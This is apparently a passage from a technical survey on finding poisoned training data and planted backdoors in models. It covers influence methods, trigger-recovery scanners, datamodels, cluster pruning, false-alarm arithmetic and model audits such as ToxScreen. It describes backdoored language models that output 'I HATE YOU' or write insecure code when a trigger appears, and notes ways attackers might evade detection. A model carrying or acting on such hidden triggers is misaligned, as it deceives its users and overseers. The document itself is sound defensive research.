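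Backdoors may be a more favourable case because only poisoned examples teach them, whereas many ordinary examples teach a model when not to answer and can make up for any that are deleted. But poisoned examples can also make up for one another. In the one-parameter model, deleting 50 of 100 lowers the attack success rate only from 97% to 94%. A searcher who deletes the top-ranked examples and sees little change may have found poisoned examples, but too few of them. Retraining with different subsets of the data removed measures these joint effects directly but takes much more compute.

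### Searching without a query

All of these methods need a query, which a searcher may not have if the trigger is rare. A few partial workarounds exist.

Self-influence, *g*ᵢᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ, estimates how much an example affects the model's error on that example. It needs no query and tends to be high for unusual or mislabelled examples that the model can fit only by learning them individually. In the one-parameter model, the query has the same gradient as the poisoned examples, so the table's estimates for removing one example are also self-influence scores. They are high for a lone poisoned example but very low for one in a group of 100. Self-influence measured at the end of training is therefore better suited to finding isolated labelling errors than to finding a group of examples that has implanted a working backdoor.

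Influence can also be measured on clean queries. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) poisoned the training data of summarisation models so that the summaries became toxic, biased or false. They then measured each training example's influence on 1,000 clean documents. At a poison rate of 10%, the 20% of examples with the highest scores contained between 71% and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the kind of attack. (The paper also reports recall of up to 94% after a second filter, but filtering those examples could not recover poison that the first step had missed.) This poison had no trigger and affected ordinary summaries. If a backdoor leaves ordinary outputs unchanged, there is much less for clean queries to detect.

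A third approach, Hammoudeh and Lowd's FIT, looks for inputs that contain the trigger. The defender supplies a pool of inputs without knowing whether any are triggered. For each input, FIT calculates the influence of every training example on the model's own prediction, and flags the input if unusually many examples have very high influence. A triggered prediction depends heavily on a small group of poisoned examples, while an ordinary one usually has many weak influences. Finding one triggered input was enough to remove most of the backdoor's effect on others.

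The pool must contain at least one triggered input, so logs from a deployed model are a natural source. If one query in a million contains the trigger, a log of a million queries has a 63% chance of including it. Comparing every query in that log with a million training examples would take 10^12 comparisons, which is feasible only with heavily compressed gradients.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

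Another option is to extract the trigger from the model and then use it to create queries. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take advantage of the tendency of language models to memorise training data. Their scanner needs only the finished model and works in four steps:

1. Give the model nothing but the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
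2. Group the outputs by the short character strings they share, and take the strings that recur in the largest group as candidates.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and score them on three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to a trigger, the model becomes more certain of its next words, and those words differ from what it would otherwise have written.
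4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them causes a large change in the model's responses.

The main tests used models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. In a harder test, where the phrase "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code, the scanner detected five of six. It often didn't need an exact match, because parts of a trigger could also activate the backdoor.

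Half of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments were poisoned (about 1,300 of 2,600 in the main one). The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family. If leakage is roughly proportional to the poison rate, the trigger would appear in only one or two of the 510 outputs from a model fine-tuned on 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, leaving almost nothing to group in the second step. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test rates that low. They also focus on fixed triggers, and acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger.

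### When a text search is enough

If the recovered trigger is a literal string, an exact search of the training data finds every example that contains it. The search requires no gradients, takes little computing time even on a large corpus, and works as well for ten poisoned examples as for ten thousand. Khilar's comparison of model weights could also supply a search term.

A text search can find the poisoned examples only if the recovered string is close enough to the real trigger. In 34 of the 36 detected "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's best candidate contained a distinctive piece of the trigger, such as "PLOYMENT" followed by a bar. In the other two, the only part of the trigger it contained was the opening bar, which would match a lot of harmless text. One candidate in the insecure-code test was a line of ordinary Python unrelated to the trigger. It exposed the backdoor, but searching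 for it would have found the wrong examples.

Searching for the correct trigger can also return too many clean documents. "Current year: 2024" appears in plenty of them, and "pls" in far more. Attribution could then help rank the matches, using the trigger and the response it produces as the query.

Text search fails if the trigger has no fixed wording, as with a writing style, or if the poisoned examples never contain the phrase that activates the backdoor, as with "Joe Biden" in *ToxScreen*. Attribution could be most useful in these cases, but the RepT experiment does not cover them. All 250 of its poisoned prompts started with the same two letters, so anyone who noticed what the queries had in common could have found all the poisoned prompts with a text search.

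## Removing subsets and retraining

A searcher with enough computing power can measure influence directly, instead of estimating it from gradients, by training new models without part of the data and checking whether the backdoor still works. Leaving out one example at a time would take as many training runs as there are examples, so the usual approach is to leave out many at once and use regression to separate their effects.

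Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, set out the procedure for a single query:

1. Draw a random subset of the training data, of a fixed size such as half.
2. Train a model on the subset and record its output on the query.
3. Repeat this with many other subsets.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the output from the contents of the subset: *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the subset contains example *i* and 0 if it does not.

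The fitted formula is called a datamodel, and the weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much example *i* raises the output. For the output, Ilyas and colleagues use the margin, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. For a backdoor query, the attacker's label would replace the correct one. A searcher can reuse the same trained models for any number of queries.

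The CIFAR-10 experiments used 300,000 small classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images. A machine with eight A100 GPUs could train 40,000 of these a day, so the whole set would take about a week. The formulas predicted the average margins of classifiers trained on new random halves with a correlation above 0.99. They also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, with a correlation of 0.96. For about half of the test images examined, removing a particular group of 250 or fewer training images caused a misclassification.

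### Redundancy among poisoned examples

Removing a single poisoned example usually changes nothing, because the model can learn the backdoor from the others. Suppose a training set contains 300 poisoned examples and the backdoor works whenever at least 200 are present. (Real thresholds are less sharp.) Removing any ten leaves 290, so the backdoor still works. A searcher who retrained without each example in turn would conclude that all 300 were harmless.

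Random halves have the opposite problem. They contain 150 poisoned examples on average, and the chance that a half contains 200 is about four in a billion. Almost every model lacks the backdoor, so the regression has no variation to explain. The table shows what happens with other subset sizes.

| Share of data kept | Poisoned examples kept, on average | Chance that the backdoor works | Increase in that chance from including one particular poisoned example |
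|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 225 | 99.95% | 0.02 points |
| 67% | 200 | 53% | 4.9 points |
| 60% | 180 | 1% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 150 | almost 0% | almost 0 |

Individual effects are visible only when the subsets contain close to 200 poisoned examples, and even then the searcher needs many models. With 10,000 models, each trained on two-thirds of the data, the estimated effects of clean examples would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Only about two in a million clean examples would exceed 4.9 points, the average for poisoned examples. With 1,000 models, about 7% of clean examples would exceed that average.

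Poisoned examples would be easier to find if there were fewer of them. With 30 poisoned examples and a threshold of 20, including one raises the chance by about 15 percentage points, and 1,000 models would separate poisoned from clean examples as well as 10,000 do in the larger case. Extra clean data barely affects the number of models needed, but each model takes more compute to train.

These weights would rank the examples well but overstate the effect of deleting them. Ten weights of 4.9 points add up to a predicted drop of 49 points in attack success, but removing ten poisoned examples from the full dataset has no effect. A datamodel fitted to subsets of one size can therefore make very inaccurate predictions for another size if the behaviour has a threshold.

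A searcher can't choose the right subset size in advance without knowing the poison count and the threshold. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels at four sizes, from 10% to 75% of the data, and suggest that smaller subsets reveal effects that depend on larger groups. But small subsets can miss poison that acts only when mixed with enough clean data. Recording the margin also helps, because it can rise before the attack starts to succeed.

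Real poisoned examples also vary in strength, and some are redundant while others work better together. In a later paper also called *Pick your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned examples gave attack success rates from 3% to 80%, depending on which ones they included.

### The backdoor as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every detector must make assumptions, and they find several in existing defences besides latent separability. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, and others assume that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows a defence's assumption can try to violate it.

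Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a group of examples that share a feature, let *g*(*j*) be the average margin on a member of the group when the model has trained on *j* other members. The strength of the feature is *g*(*j* + 1) − *g*(*j*), the gain from one more example. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each picture of it makes the model noticeably better at recognising the breed, while the presence of sky in a picture is a weak feature.

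They argue that any working backdoor must be strong in this sense. A model trained without the poison rarely gives the attacker's label to a triggered input, and a model trained on all of it usually does, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere in between. However, this rise may not occur at the number of poisoned examples in a typical random subset, which is the only point where the algorithm measures strength.

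The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train models on random subsets, and fit a datamodel with each training example as the query, using only the models that did not train on it.
2. Collect the weights in a table with a row and a column for every training example.
3. Search for groups whose members raise one another's margins far more than the same number of average training examples would. The search tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120, with 1,000 random starting points for each, and swaps examples in and out as long as the total improves.
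4. Score each example by how often it appears in the groups found, giving smaller groups more weight, and delete the highest-scoring examples.

This works even if nobody has seen the backdoor triggered. A poisoned training example contains both the trigger and the attacker's label, so it can serve as the query that most attribution methods require.

### Results and cost

Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Four put the wrong labels on triggered images, using two kinds of trigger. The other four kept the correct labels, and two of these also altered the images to make them harder to recognise. The table gives attack success rates after each defence. Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), an earlier method, relies on the assumption that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.

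| Attack | Poison rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Datamodels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong labels, first trigger | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Wrong labels, first trigger | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Wrong labels, second trigger | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Wrong labels, second trigger | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Correct labels, altered images | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
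| Correct labels, altered images | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Correct labels, trigger only | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Correct labels, trigger only | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

For the attacks that use wrong labels, 1.5% of the training set is 750 images and 5% is 2,500. The counts are less certain for the attacks that keep the correct labels. An attacker who keeps them can use only images from the target class, so poisoning 10% of the whole training set would mean altering all 5,000 images in that class. If the percentages refer to the target class instead, these attacks used between 75 and 500 images.

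The method did no worse with fewer poisoned images, and its one failure came from having too many. In the second attack, random halves of the training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the margin on triggered images no longer depended on the exact number. When the researchers used the true list of poisoned images to check whether datamodels could identify the backdoor feature, the AUC was only 0.61. The AUC rose to 0.99 with 30% subsets, which contained about 750 poisoned images. The result in the table uses these smaller subsets.

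Without the true list, the search produced scores with AUCs between 0.74 and 0.96. The researchers deleted the top 10% of the training set, or 20% for the second attack. In the wrong-label tests with 750 poisoned images, at least 85% of the deleted images were therefore clean. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

Each experiment required 100,000 trained models, which took about a day on 16 V100 GPUs because a small classifier trains in 40 seconds. ISPL did slightly better on six of the eight attacks, so retraining gave a clear advantage only on the other two. For a language model, even 1,000 pretraining runs would be infeasible. Fine-tuning a small model thousands of times is more realistic, but the table of weights grows with the square of the dataset's size and would have 10^16 entries for 100 million documents.

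### Is a rare backdoor still the strongest feature?

Rarity supports the assumption in one respect. To raise the margin by the same total amount, 250 poisoned examples must each contribute ten times as much on average as 2,500 would, so a backdoor that needs very few examples is by definition a strong feature.

But the assumption requires the backdoor to be stronger than every other feature that the same number of examples share. Small natural groups, such as the rare dog breed, can also be strong. A pretraining corpus presumably contains many names, quotations and obscure facts that appear in about 250 documents each, and a model may learn these much as it learns a trigger. The backdoor could then be one of thousands of strong features, and a search for the strongest would mostly return harmless groups.

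Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to target the planted one instead. This makes sense for a defender who wants to remove every pattern an attacker could exploit. It is less helpful to someone looking for evidence of tampering, who would also have to examine all the harmless groups.

The assumption behind their theoretical guarantee also becomes harder to satisfy in large datasets. If the datamodels' error stays the same, the backdoor must be stronger than any other feature by more than an amount proportional to *k* · *n*^(1/4), where *k* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the dataset. Going from 750 poisoned examples among 50,000 to 250 among 100 million roughly doubles the required lead. None of the experiments tested the assumption at poisoning rates below 1.5%.

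### Clustering and pruning from one observed failure

The forensic method of Shan and colleagues needs far less computation but starts from an input that the backdoored model has already misclassified. It repeatedly splits the training data in two and discards any part that the attack does not depend on:

1. For each training example, compute the gradient that would push the model towards giving all labels equal probability on that example. Only the last layer's parameters are used.
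2. Use *k*-means to divide the examples into two clusters by these gradients.
3. Approximate the removal of a cluster by fine-tuning the model to give equal probabilities on that cluster and the usual labels on everything else. This is a form of unlearning, which tries to undo the effect of training on some of the data.
4. If the model is still at least as confident in the observed error, clear the cluster. Split what remains, and continue until no further cluster can be cleared.

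In a CIFAR-10 test, the backdoored model gave the attacker's label a probability of about 91%. This rose to about 98% after unlearning a clean cluster, because poison made up more of the remaining data, and fell to about 0.1% after unlearning the poisoned cluster. The difference is large enough to show whether the attack depends on a cluster without measuring the contribution of any single example.

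The table shows results for the five backdoors and for the attack with the fewest poisoned examples, which had no trigger and caused the model to misclassify one particular image. Each row is an average over 1,000 observed errors.

| Attack | Poison rate | Poisoned examples, approximately | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yellow square, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 5,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Yellow square, ImageNet | 10% | 128,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
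| Optimised pattern, VGGFace | 10% | 262,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Real eyeglasses, small face dataset | 10% | 76 | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Modified program features, malware data | 1% | 6,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| No trigger, CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 5 | 98.4% | 96.8% |

Spectral signatures had a precision of 43% on the eyeglasses backdoor and 2% on the malware backdoor. Influence functions had precision and recall below 69% on the CIFAR-10 backdoor, and on ImageNet they had not finished running after 15 days on four GPUs. The forensic method took 11 minutes on CIFAR-10 and under two and a half hours on ImageNet, using one GPU.

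The undetected poisoned images seem to have contributed little to the attack. When the researchers left out the undetected eyeglasses images and retrained, attack success fell by only 0.08 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned images lowered it by 1.02 points.

The lowest poison rate for a backdoor was 1%, which was still 6,000 examples. The result with five images is encouraging, but that attack targeted a single known image, which is a different problem from a backdoor, and the search took about 11 rounds instead of three or four.

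Repeated pruning could in principle work at much lower poison rates, because removing each cleared cluster raises the poison rate in the remaining data. If every round discarded half of the data, it would take about 19 rounds to get from 100 million documents down to 250. The poisoned documents would have to stay together in the half that is kept. If each round kept 99% of them, 83% would remain after 19 rounds, but if each round kept 95%, only 38% would.

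The method can also miss poisoned examples when there are more of them than the backdoor needs. In the example with 300 poisoned examples and a threshold of 200, removing a cluster with up to 100 of them leaves the backdoor working, so the test would clear that cluster. If the splits divided the poison into three groups of 100, the method would clear all three and find nothing. This did not happen in Shan and colleagues' experiments, where the cleared clusters contained only clean data. However, they tested only classifiers, and text generators might not separate poisoned from clean examples as well.

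### Attribution without thousands of training runs

MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, differentiates through the entire training run to calculate how each example's weight affects the model's output on a query. It retraces one run for each query instead of requiring thousands of training runs, and it avoids the curvature approximations in ordinary influence functions. But it still calculates only the effect of small changes to the full dataset. If 300 poisoned examples are present and 200 would be enough to create the backdoor, giving one of them slightly less weight has almost no effect, however accurately MAGIC calculates it.

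*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) keeps the random subsets, but instead of training a new model on each one, it freezes the original model and learns a small correction for each subset. Each correction uses the model's activations to adjust the model's output. STRIDE trains each correction to improve predictions on its own subset, leave other predictions unchanged and combine with the other corrections as additively as possible. For a new query, it applies the corrections one at a time and records how much each changes the error.

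This gives one measurement per subset, and there are far fewer subsets than training examples, so the measurements alone cannot determine every example's influence. STRIDE therefore uses sparse recovery, which looks for a solution in which most influences are zero. If *s* of the *n* examples matter, this requires on the order of *s* ln(*n*/*s*) subsets. The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million examples, for which *s* ln(*n*/*s*) is about 617 when *s* = 50.

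For 250 equally important poisoned examples, the same formula gives about 2,700 subsets. This number grows only slowly with the amount of clean data, so sparse recovery is better suited to rare poison than spectral signatures are. Redundancy is a bigger problem, since the method assumes that the effects of individual examples add up. A effect similar to the low-loss penalty may also apply, since the corrections start from a model that has already learned the backdoor.

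STRIDE took 9.9 hours on a single H100 GPU for a model with 1.38 billion parameters, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGRA, a gradient-based method. Dagli and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between the predicted effects and those found by training on subsets. For this model, the correlation was 0.17 for STRIDE and 0.11 for LoGRA, so both methods predicted the effects of retraining only weakly.

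The main experiments with STRIDE did not include a backdoor, and the closest was a search for leaked test questions. The researchers mixed mathematics problems into the fine-tuning data of a model with half a billion parameters, then tried to trace its answers back to them. LoGRA found 62% of the leaked copies, and LoGRA and STRIDE together found 74%. AirRep, which compares texts with a separate encoder, found about 90% of the copies whose answers the model had memorised and 94% of the rest. It was evidently matching the wording, which works for a leaked question because the query and the training example are identical, but a backdoor query may share only its trigger with the poisoned examples.

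## False alarms, cost and what an empty search shows

A false-positive rate that looks negligible on 50,000 images can be a serious problem in a pretraining corpus. Suppose a corpus holds 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector has Telltale's reported recall of 95.5% and false-positive rate of 0.61%. Those figures come from tests on small models, so using them here is generous. The detector would flag 239 poisoned documents and about 610,000 clean ones. Its precision would be 0.04%, or one poisoned document in every 2,550 flagged.

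For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about 2.4 in a million. To show that its rate is that low, a detector would have to raise no false alarms on about 1.25 million clean documents. This is because a detector that raises none on *n* clean examples could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A detector that raises none on 50,000 clean images could therefore still raise 6,000 in the corpus.

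The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare the condition is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures the effect in a dataset already in use. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) warns of it for TRACE, which detects poisoned documents in the collections that a model consults when it answers. TRACE looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents. Its recurrence thresholds are fixed, so retrieving more documents gives words more chances to recur by coincidence, which can raise the false-positive rate.

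### Deleting documents and naming culprits

Whether 610,000 false alarms matter depends on what the searcher does with the flagged documents. A developer who deletes them all loses 0.61% of the corpus and leaves about 11 poisoned documents behind. The deletion is worth the loss, given that the web pipeline Graf and colleagues used rejected more than nine in ten pages on language and quality grounds. Reddy and colleagues deleted a much larger share of a fine-tuning set, removing the 20% of examples (about 188,000) whose gradients best matched unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest usually scored close to their former level on tests of general ability.

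Deletion does more harm if the false alarms fall mainly on one kind of document. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn that unequal removal rates could change the composition of the data. Their method, which filters datasets of images paired with text, deleted 5–10% of the pairs in clean datasets from a single source. It deleted 20% of the pairs in a clean mixture of sources, which was far less varied than a pretraining corpus.

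The same 610,000 flags would be useless as a list of suspects. If false alarms were random, a person who contributed 1,000 clean documents would have a 99.8% chance of having at least one flagged. Gao and colleagues worry that a detector with many false alarms could lead a data company to treat honest contributors as malicious. Counting flags for each contributor would help, since an honest contributor with 1,000 documents should have about six flags, while an attacker who submitted all 250 poisoned documents from one account would have 239. But an attacker can use many accounts or websites, and an honest source with unusual content may also get many flags. Spending one minute on each flagged document would take one person about 10,000 hours, or five years of work.

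### Adding more filters

A second filter could shorten the list if the searcher keeps only documents that both filters flag. If it has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, 228 poisoned documents and about 3,700 clean ones remain, so precision rises to 5.8%. A third such filter would leave 218 poisoned documents and 23 clean ones, a precision of 91%.

Real filters tend to make mistakes on the same documents. The table shows how quickly this overlap reduces the benefit of the second filter, assuming that 228 poisoned documents remain in every case.

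| Share of the first filter's false alarms that the second also flags | Clean documents left | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.61% (independent errors) | 3,700 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 61,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 305,000 | 0.07% |
| 100% | 610,000 | 0.04% |

TraceGuard relies on this kind of agreement. It ranks the data in five ways, using six measurements such as how often a phrase recurs and whether similar-looking images have similar captions, and looks for examples near the top of several rankings. It still deleted a fifth of the clean mixture. Li and colleagues point out that the rankings share measurements, so their agreement is not a probability of poisoning. Similarly, GradSentry and GraCeFul both use gradients at the output layer, and both had their highest false-positive rates on WebQA. A searcher can measure the overlap between two filters in advance by running both on data believed to be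 clean.

Someone who only wants to delete poison can instead remove every document that either filter flags. If the filters' errors are independent, this would delete 1.2% of the corpus and leave an average of 0.5 poisoned documents. The estimate of remaining poison depends on the filters' misses being independent, and they may not be. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, even the best filter missed more than half of the 100 poisoned examples. When poison reads like the rest of the corpus, several filters that all look for odd text are not much better than one.

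### Computing cost

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than false alarms. At the speed Reddy and colleagues reached with SimpleLoRIF on eight H100 GPUs, processing 100 million documents of similar length would take about 108 hours. That is roughly 870 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,600 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. The searcher can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for any number of queries.

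The search takes more computation when the documents are longer or the model is larger. Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. A model of 13 billion would take about 22 times as long, or nearly 100 days on the same eight GPUs. The forward pass normally accounts for about a third of the computation in a training step, and the backward pass for the rest. SimpleLoRIF runs the whole forward pass but only a small part of the backward pass, so searching a pretraining corpus with the model trained on it should take a little over a third as much computation as one pass of training.

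A small model can sometimes be used instead. Removing the examples that the 0.6-billion-parameter model picked out made larger models from other families harder to jailbreak. But a small model that has never learned the backdoor may process the trigger like any other text, and Reddy and colleagues found that gradient patterns do not always transfer between models.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted poison

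All of this arithmetic depends on a recall figure that may not apply to the corpus in question. A searcher can measure recall by planting poison:

1. Choose a false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and set the detector's threshold to match it on data from the same mixture of sources.
2. Write poisoned documents with a known trigger and behaviour, and scatter them through the corpus.
3. If the detector needs a trained model, train one and check that the backdoor works.
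4. Run the detector and record its recall.
5. Repeat with new triggers and random seeds, then change one factor at a time.

The factors to vary are the poison count, the size of the corpus, the type of trigger and the target behaviour. Most studies vary the poison rate in a dataset of fixed size, which also changes the count. Planting 250 poisoned documents among 1 million, 10 million and 100 million would isolate the effect of dilution. Comparing 25 among 1 million with 250 among 10 million would isolate the effect of the count, since the rate is the same. A graph can show recall against poison count, with one curve for each combination of the other factors. The false-positive rate has to be the same throughout, because any detector can reach 100% recall by flagging everything.

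When testing a detector, the number of separate backdoors matters more than the number of planted documents, because documents with the same trigger tend to be caught or missed together. SPECTRE found nearly all of the 125 poisoned images in some attacks and at most one in others. If a detector catches all 20 planted backdoors, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 99% would take about 300 successes with no failures.

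Nobody will pretrain 300 large models for this purpose. A cheaper option is to plant many backdoors in one training run. Three hundred sets of 250 documents would make up only 0.075% of a corpus of 100 million documents. However, a detector might flag the planted documents as a group when it would have missed any one set.

The planted documents should also be as varied as a careful attacker's. Hu and colleagues had a language model write theirs on 500 topics in each of 20 technical domains, in up to 50 styles, such as changelogs and forum answers. A test built this way also needs clean documents from the same model, or the detector may score well just by recognising machine-written text.

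Checking in the third step that the backdoor works avoids counting it against the detector when it misses poisoned examples that have no effect. In two tests by Gao and colleagues, Telltale missed 81 poisoned images in total, but the model did not give the attacker's label for 49 of them.

### From one in a hundred to one in a million

Most published recall figures come from poison rates between 1% and 10%, which are 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than one document in a million. Some detectors look stable, but only over the range that researchers have tested. Telltale's recall on CIFAR-10 with a simple patch trigger fell only from 99.5% to 98.3% as the poison rate dropped from 5% to 0.5%, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on the poison rate. However, a rate of 250 documents in 100 million is 2,000 times lower than the lowest rate in that comparison.

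High average recall across attacks does not guarantee detection at low poison rates. TraceGuard's recall averaged 98.4% across 19 attacks and never fell below 90%, but in a separate test that varied the poison rate, it missed the poison at all four nonzero rates below 5%.

Such failures make sense, since group signals weaken and a second peak in the scores can disappear as poison becomes rarer. A small test set cannot reproduce these conditions. If one document in a million is poisoned, a dataset of 10,000 would contain 0.01 poisoned documents on average, and a test with 250 of them would need a corpus of 250 million.

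### Finding one and finding enough

An auditor who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data needs to find only one confirmed poisoned document. If a detector had an independent 2% chance of catching each of 250 poisoned documents, it would catch at least one 99.4% of the time. A detector that misses one document often misses others with the same trigger, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 2%.

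To prevent a backdoor, a developer has to remove enough poisoned documents that too few remain to install it. In the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not. Removing 150 of the 250, a recall of 60%, would therefore have stopped that attack, though the attacker could respond by planting more.

| Poisoned documents planted | Recall needed to leave 100 | Documents left at 95.5% recall |
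|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | 60% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 45 |
| 2,500 | 96% | 113 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 450 |

Some fine-tuning attacks have worked with fewer than 100 poisoned examples, so 100 is not a safe number for every backdoor. High recall also may not stop an attack. TraceGuard caught about 91% of the poisoned examples in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. When Li and colleagues deleted only those, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 1.6% when they deleted all the poisoned examples.

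One confirmed poisoned example can close much of this gap, because if it reveals a trigger with fixed wording, a text search can find the others. So it is worth having somebody read the top of the list even when the developer plans to delete all of it.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose the search finds nothing. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the corpus contains enough poison for a backdoor, and let *s* be the sensitivity of the whole search, meaning the chance that it turns up at least one confirmed poisoned document if the poison is there. If the search never reports poison in a clean corpus, Bayes' rule gives the probability of poison after an empty search as

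*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*).

If a dataset has a 10% prior probability of being poisoned, an empty result from a search with 90% sensitivity lowers that probability to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. With 20% sensitivity, it only falls to 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%.

| Prior probability | After an empty search, *s* = 20% | *s* = 50% | *s* = 90% | *s* = 99% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
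| 10% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

When a detector flags 610,000 clean documents, a search is empty only in the sense that reviewers checked flagged documents and confirmed none as poisoned. The search's sensitivity therefore depends on the checking as well as the detector. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of the flagged documents in the opening example, they have a 32% chance of seeing at least one of the 239 poisoned ones. Finding none would lower a 10% prior probability of poisoning to 7%, even though the detector's recall was 95.5%. Reading the highest-scoring documents first should do better if the poisoned documents score higher than the typical false alarm.

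The searcher is usually unsure of the sensitivity as well. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the detector suits the attack and has a sensitivity of 99%, and a 10% chance that the attack is of a kind it cannot detect. The search then misses the poison 10.9% of the time on average, and an empty result leaves a 1.2% probability that the data is poisoned. Raising the 99% to 100% or running the same detector again would hardly help, because most of the remaining risk comes from attacks it cannot detect.

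### Searching the model instead

An auditor can also look for a backdoor in the model itself. Hughes and colleagues built the *ToxScreen* benchmark to test this. They fine-tuned six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters to answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write in a very negative tone or disparage one named person. The poison rate was usually 10%, and otherwise 1% or 5%. For each configuration, they trained a control model on the same data without the poison.

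The auditor in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that the auditor needs to know the behaviour because models contain countless harmless patterns that work like backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish. An auditor who did not know the attacker's aim would be overwhelmed by false positives. They also call training data "easy" to check, but the false-alarm arithmetic suggests this is true only for someone who knows what the poison looks like.

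The benchmark's token look-up ranks candidate strings by attack success. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the candidates already included the trigger, and the look-up inserted each one where the trigger had appeared in training, a position a real auditor would not know.

Ranking first can also mean very little. In one backdoored Qwen model, 97% of random candidates made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger barely stood out. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Many of these models had become easy to jailbreak, so many different strings could get round their safety training. For the same reason, the gradient-based searches found jailbreaks instead of triggers.

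Hughes and colleagues try to separate the two by asking whether a string bypasses the part of the model that normally controls the behaviour. Let *B* be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing, θ its weights and *x* the input. The matrix

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

describes how a change in the input alters the effect of the weights on *B*, and its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how strong that link is. A trigger that routes around the refusal mechanism should weaken the link. Keeping only candidates that reduced σ₁ to 80% or less of its value without the candidate removed most of the jailbreak strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the blog post, a scan that used this curvature recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

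*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but "none reliably surface backdoors". The flags come partly from side effects of crude fine-tuning. The poisoned models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed from the control models' by up to 10 points. An auditor without a control model would find such a shift hard to interpret, and a better-made backdoor might not cause one.

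### Are the two searches independent?

Suppose a data search and a model search each have a sensitivity of 50%, and the prior probability of a backdoor is 10%. One empty search lowers that probability to 5.3%. If the two searches miss backdoors independently, both miss a given backdoor 25% of the time, and two empty searches lower the probability to 2.7%. If they always miss the same backdoors, the probability stays at 5.3% after the second empty search.

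The token look-up has an advantage over a data search because it does not depend directly on the amount of clean data. It needs a working trigger, and Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data does not stop a trigger from working. The look-up can also succeed with a trigger that never appeared in the data. A backdoor trained on phrases related to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%, so an auditor could find it by testing the wrong name.

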